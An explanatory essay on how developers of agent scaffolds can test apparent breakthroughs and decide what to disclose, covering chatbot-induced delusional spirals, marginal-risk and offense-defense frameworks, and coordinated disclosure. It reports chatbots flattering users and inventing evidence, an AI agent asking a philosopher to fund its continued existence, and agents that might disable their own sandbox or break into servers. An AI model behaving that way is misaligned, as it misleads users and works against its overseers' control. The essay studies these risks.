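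The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, a guide on LessWrong, describes a typical discovery as a new framework for AI alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), "often involving evolution or recursion". People who build self-improving agents are therefore at particular risk of mistaking such an idea for a real discovery.

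Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and two felt they had to tell authorities about their discoveries. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. A language model did most of the labelling and agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time on a sample. Because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed, their study can't show how common such episodes are.

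Intelligence alone is not enough to protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot answers with one of two pieces of evidence. Each piece has a 60% chance of favouring the true claim and otherwise favours the false one, so each piece she hears changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. If she hears 12 more pieces for the false claim than for the true one, she becomes over 99% sure of the false claim.

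A chatbot that always flatters its user, and invents evidence when it needs to, brings half of the simulated users to that point within 100 rounds. Making the chatbot truthful helps but doesn't solve the problem, because it can still choose which facts to mention. When the user leans the wrong way, only 40% of the facts support her view, but a chatbot with two facts to choose from has at least one that supports it 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Warning users about flattery also reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

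The model leaves out tiredness, pride and friends, so it gives no estimate of how often real people are misled. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, a June 2026 review proposed a similar "amplification spiral" as a hypothesis that still needs clinical testing.

### Evidence to gather before contacting anyone

In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the LessWrong user eggsyntax (2025) recommends first asking a leading chatbot that has never seen the idea, with its memory turned off. The discoverer should describe the idea without saying whose it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. If the answer is critical, they shouldn't take it back to the chatbot that helped develop the idea, which will probably explain the criticism away. They should then publicly register a specific prediction and run an experiment that would expose the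 idea if it were false.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* is more pessimistic about the first step. It advises treating a chatbot's praise as worthless, and says that asking for brutal honesty is little better, because if a chatbot criticizes everything, its criticism doesn't separate good ideas from bad. Both guides can be right if the developer uses the second chatbot to find specific errors that a person can check, and ignores its overall opinion.

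A commenter replied to eggsyntax that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and that knowing the state of the art matters more. That is true of science in general, but a claim about an agent is unusually easy to test because anyone can run the agent. Before writing to a specialist, its developer should have:

- a claim in one sentence, such as "after 20 rounds it solves 45% of tasks it has never seen, up from 30%"
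- the original scaffold's score with the same model, tasks and budget
- results from several runs, including the bad ones
- complete logs, with the model's version and the cost
- a comparison with published systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine
- a result from somebody else who ran it on a clean machine

Many apparent gains will disappear at this stage. If two equally good versions each solve about a third of 60 tasks, chance alone will put them more than 17 percentage points apart about one time in 20. So the improvement from 30% to 45% in the example would need more than 60 tasks to be convincing.

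Nobody should run a dangerous experiment just to get an expert's attention. MrLight could only have proved that the imagined program worked by starting it. A developer with a similar fear can test one component offline, use a weaker model, or simulate the targets, and then explain why they stopped there. If an agent has already broken into somebody's server, the developer should report the break-in immediately and work on the statistics later.

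### How a body could sort the messages

Daniel Stenberg, creator of the data-transfer program curl, has tried several ways of filtering bad reports. In 2019, his project began paying people who found security flaws, and AI later made it easy to produce convincing-looking reports. According to LWN, he added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could create new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly worked to some degree. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he wrote that the bad submissions "take a serious mental toll". The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them to GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

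Asking about AI use was also the wrong test, because Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Ending payments discourages people who want money, but it wouldn't have stopped Brooks, who wanted to save the internet.

A body that advises developers would do better to sort messages by whether it can reproduce their claims. Suppose it receives 1,000 messages, of which two are correct and important, and has a test that passes 90% of correct claims and 2% of mistaken ones. About 22 messages would pass, and one in 12 would be correct, instead of one in 500. For a coding agent, the test could be a set of unpublished tasks that the body runs in its own sandbox. Senders could pay the model fees, perhaps $20 for a small model, which would also discourage mass mailings. Staff should still read a few rejected messages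 each month to see what the test is missing. Reports of harm in progress need a separate route.

Some of the senders will be AI agents. Tom's Guide reports that one emailed the philosopher Toby Ord to ask him to fund its continued existence. The body could require a named person who is willing to answer questions, although an agent could invent one.

Brooks might have recovered sooner if somebody had sent him a short, polite refusal. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions* explains that researchers who study AI consciousness wrote a public guide because they were getting more and more emails from people who thought their chatbot was conscious. A guide takes much less time than individual replies. Counting the mistaken messages is also worthwhile, because the emails to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 were wrong about the universe but were one of the first signs that ChatGPT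 was harming some of its users.

### Telling people spreads the idea

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Joliot's team created one in 1939 by publishing the finding that fission releases neutrons. An adviser who hears about a dangerous agent might tell a colleague, lose a laptop containing the details, or decide to build the agent.

But secrecy also keeps mistakes from being caught. Michigan Public describes a man called James who believed ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer to free it. He told nobody at OpenAI because he feared the company would shut it down, and his friends didn't know how deeply he was involved. He realised what had happened only when he read about Brooks in a newspaper. A false idea isn't an information hazard in this sense, but the person who has it usually can't tell it is false without telling someone something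 about it.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Some people think developers should publish nearly everything. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for publishing models' weights. Published weights let more people decide how a model should behave, adapt it to new purposes and run it without sending private data to a company. Scientists can repeat an experiment even after a company retires its own models, outsiders can investigate a model's faults, and small firms can compete with large ones. These benefits are real, although several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that host or publish open software and models. A scaffold is even easier to inspect, because programmers can read its code but can't simply read a model's weights.

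Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk, the added risk that Yannic Kilcher challenged his critics to show. Suppose a hobbyist has written a scaffold that is good at finding software flaws.

1. **Identify the threat.** Someone with little training might use the scaffold to break into small companies' outdated websites.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Criminals already have free scanning tools and other agents, and in Epoch AI's Firefox tests an open model's attacks cost about $1,000 each.
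3. **Describe the existing defences.** Automatic updates and backups help, but many small companies have nobody to look after them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The hobbyist runs the same model in the new scaffold and in the best public one, against copies of old software on an isolated machine. If the new scaffold succeeds on one attempt in five instead of one in ten, at the same cost per attempt, a $1,000 attack now costs $500.
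5. **Ask how easily people could defend against it.** Companies could use the scaffold to find their own flaws first, provided that they hear about it and have somebody to make the repairs.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The result might not hold for other software, or with next year's model.

The answer depends heavily on the threat. The same scaffold might add nothing to the risk of agents insulting volunteers, because existing agents can already do that.

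In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in making sexual images of people without their consent. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left the analysis incomplete. Their conclusion about software assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Epoch AI's result with Firefox casts doubt on that assumption, because the attacks were ready before users had received the updates. However, Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself, and AI helped people find more than a hundred faults in curl. The six steps are still useful, but the 2024 verdict is based on old evidence.

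The framework covers only intentional misuse of known kinds, so it could miss an attack that no person intended, as the one on Scott Shambaugh may have been. It also doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

Its baseline also moves with each release. If ten hobbyists in turn publish scaffolds that each make an attack 10% cheaper, each can say that they added little to what was already public. But together they have cut the attack's cost by 65%, dividing up the harm as Glover's bandits did.

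### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, would ask the ten hobbyists what decision they would want the whole field to make. They tell researchers to ignore the replacement argument, which is that another group will soon publish the same thing. Glover doubted that such questions settle what one person should do. A reasonable compromise is to count what attackers can already download but give little weight to what somebody might publish later, because that is a prediction that suits the developer.

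Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. They gain most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. An insight helps experts most, code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. The difference between publishing an insight and publishing code has since become less clear, because coding agents can help turn an insight into code.

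Knowledge of a weakness helps defenders only if a solution is possible, somebody works on it, and it reaches everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Social habits can be even harder to change. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice.

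From such examples, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion shows that "openness improves security", a sound rule for many software flaws, needs a separate argument for agents. It doesn't show that developers should publish less overall, because Shevlane and Dafoe offer no measurements and leave out the ordinary benefits of science.

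They also suggest extending the comparison to accidents by replacing attackers with careless users. In that case, the developer can often fix the technology itself before publishing.

### Why nobody can patch a capability

In computer security, people who find a flaw usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They report it privately to the software's maker, who confirms it and sends users a fix. The finder then publishes the details. The finder sets a deadline because the maker might otherwise delay forever. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install the fix if the maker releases it in time. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

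AI developers borrowed this idea early. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who replicated the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that several months was too long, because software researchers often wait only about a month.

The comparison is misleading because a fault and a capability are different problems. A fault is something the maker didn't intend, and its details are mostly harmless once users have installed the fix. An agent that writes persuasive abuse or breaks into outdated websites is working correctly. No single maker can repair everything it might be used against, and the method is still dangerous after a 90-day disclosure period ends.

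A deadline helps only if somebody can do something useful before it expires. A company that rents out models might learn to recognise the scaffold's requests, for example, or GitHub might give maintainers a way to block agents. If the scaffold finds flaws in particular programs, its developer can report each flaw in the usual way while keeping the scaffold private. But the developer should confirm the flaws first and report them at a pace the maintainers can handle, because five hundred unchecked reports would overburden a project's maintainers, as bad reports did at curl.

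### How much to disclose

Developers can disclose a system a little at a time, and stop when the adviser knows enough to answer the question.

| What the developer discloses | Who could receive it | What they could check | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | A safety institute or a possible adviser | Almost nothing | That the goal is within reach |
| Its test results | An evaluator or independent researcher | Whether the comparison is fair and the gain is larger than chance | How capable it is, and hints about the method from the logs |
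| An outline of the method | One or two specialists | Whether the idea is new or has a known flaw | Enough for a coding agent to attempt a copy |
| The code | A trusted reviewer who agrees to confidentiality in writing | What the program can do, including whether its safeguards work | The whole scaffold |
| The weights | An evaluator with secure computers | How the model behaves, and how easily further training removes its refusals | The whole model |

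If a system is really new, announcing only that it exists is the worst option, because nobody can check the claim but rivals learn that the goal is worth pursuing, as the German physicists did from Joliot. This hardly matters for an ordinary coding agent, because everyone already knows such agents work.

Test results are a much better starting point, and a developer can make them more convincing without revealing the method. The evaluator can send tasks for the developer to run the agent on at home, and the developer returns its answers. This can expose an inflated score, but the evaluator has to reveal the tasks, and a dishonest developer could have a person solve them. Letting the evaluator use a hosted copy makes cheating harder, because a person would struggle to answer as quickly as an agent.

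An adviser needs the code to answer some questions, such as whether the agent could switch off its own sandbox, because a list of scores won't show this. Most hobbyists don't retrain models, so they will never have to decide whether to share weights. Those who do can often offer hosted access instead, unless the adviser needs to find out what happens when somebody trains the model further.

Each additional reader also adds to the risk of a leak. If everyone who sees the code has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five readers and 64% with 50. A developer who wants many opinions can share the test results widely and give the code only to the few people who can't answer the developer's question without it.
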